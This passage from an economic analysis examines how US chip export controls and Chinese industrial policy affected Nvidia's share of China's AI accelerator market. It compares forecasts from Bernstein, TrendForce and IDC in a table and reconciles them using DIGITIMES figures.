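The two sides also disagree about the harm to American companies. Huang argues that lost Chinese sales reduce American jobs and tax revenue, and ITIF warns of less money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no effect of the recent chip controls on innovation. That result is easy to believe for Nvidia, given its record revenue, but a smaller company that depended on China might fare worse.

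Others argue that China's government would have displaced Nvidia whatever the US did. Bonnet and colleagues found that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, and thought the likely reason was new factories planned years earlier. The state fund behind many of these factories had invested about $20 billion in its first phase and added $28 billion in a second phase from 2019. According to 3DTested, a draft of China's next five-year plan again called for self-reliance in chips.

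Beijing's industrial policy explains why China would eventually have had a large chip industry, but not why Nvidia's share fell so fast. Most of China's new chip factories make ordinary chips rather than accelerators. Eight years after *Made in China 2025* set its targets, Chinese vendors still had only about 10% of the accelerator market. Beijing's easing of restrictions on Nvidia in July 2026 also suggests that it was unwilling to exclude the company regardless of the consequences. Without the US controls, Beijing would probably have reduced Nvidia's share more slowly, starting with government buyers and inference.

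### Forecasts of Nvidia's share

The brokerage Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share would fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in 2026. ABC News reported that Bernstein's estimate for 2025 was about 40%. Bernstein expected Huawei's share to reach about 50% in 2026.

TrendForce made a similar but less extreme forecast in June. It expected foreign suppliers' combined share of China's AI server market to fall to 21%, with independent Chinese chipmakers taking 56% and Chinese internet companies' own chips the other 23% (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*).

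| Source | Whose share | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Nvidia | 66% | about 40% | about 8% (forecast) |
| TrendForce | All foreign suppliers | about 63% | 34% | 21% (forecast) |
| IDC | Nvidia | at most 65% | 55% | 34% (first half) |

Bernstein's forecast can't come true if IDC's figures are right. IDC expects total shipments to grow 19% in 2026, to about 4.8 million cards. Nvidia had shipped 678,000 by the end of June, which would be 14% of that total even if it shipped nothing more.

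The forecast may be much more accurate for powerful chips alone. The three sources nearly agreed about 2024 but differed widely on 2025, most likely because IDC counts many weak cards that the others leave out. If about 1.4 million of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards in 2025 were weak and Chinese vendors shipped about 900,000 high-end accelerators, as DIGITIMES's figures imply, Nvidia would have had about 43% of the high-end market, close to Bernstein's 40%. This assumes that all of AMD's cards were also high-end.

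The same approach gives an even lower figure for 2026. DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators that year. Nvidia's licensed sales up to late October were about 100,000 chips, or roughly 4% of the combined total. Including smuggled chips would raise the figure, as would any further licensed sales, but Nvidia halted licensed shipments in November.
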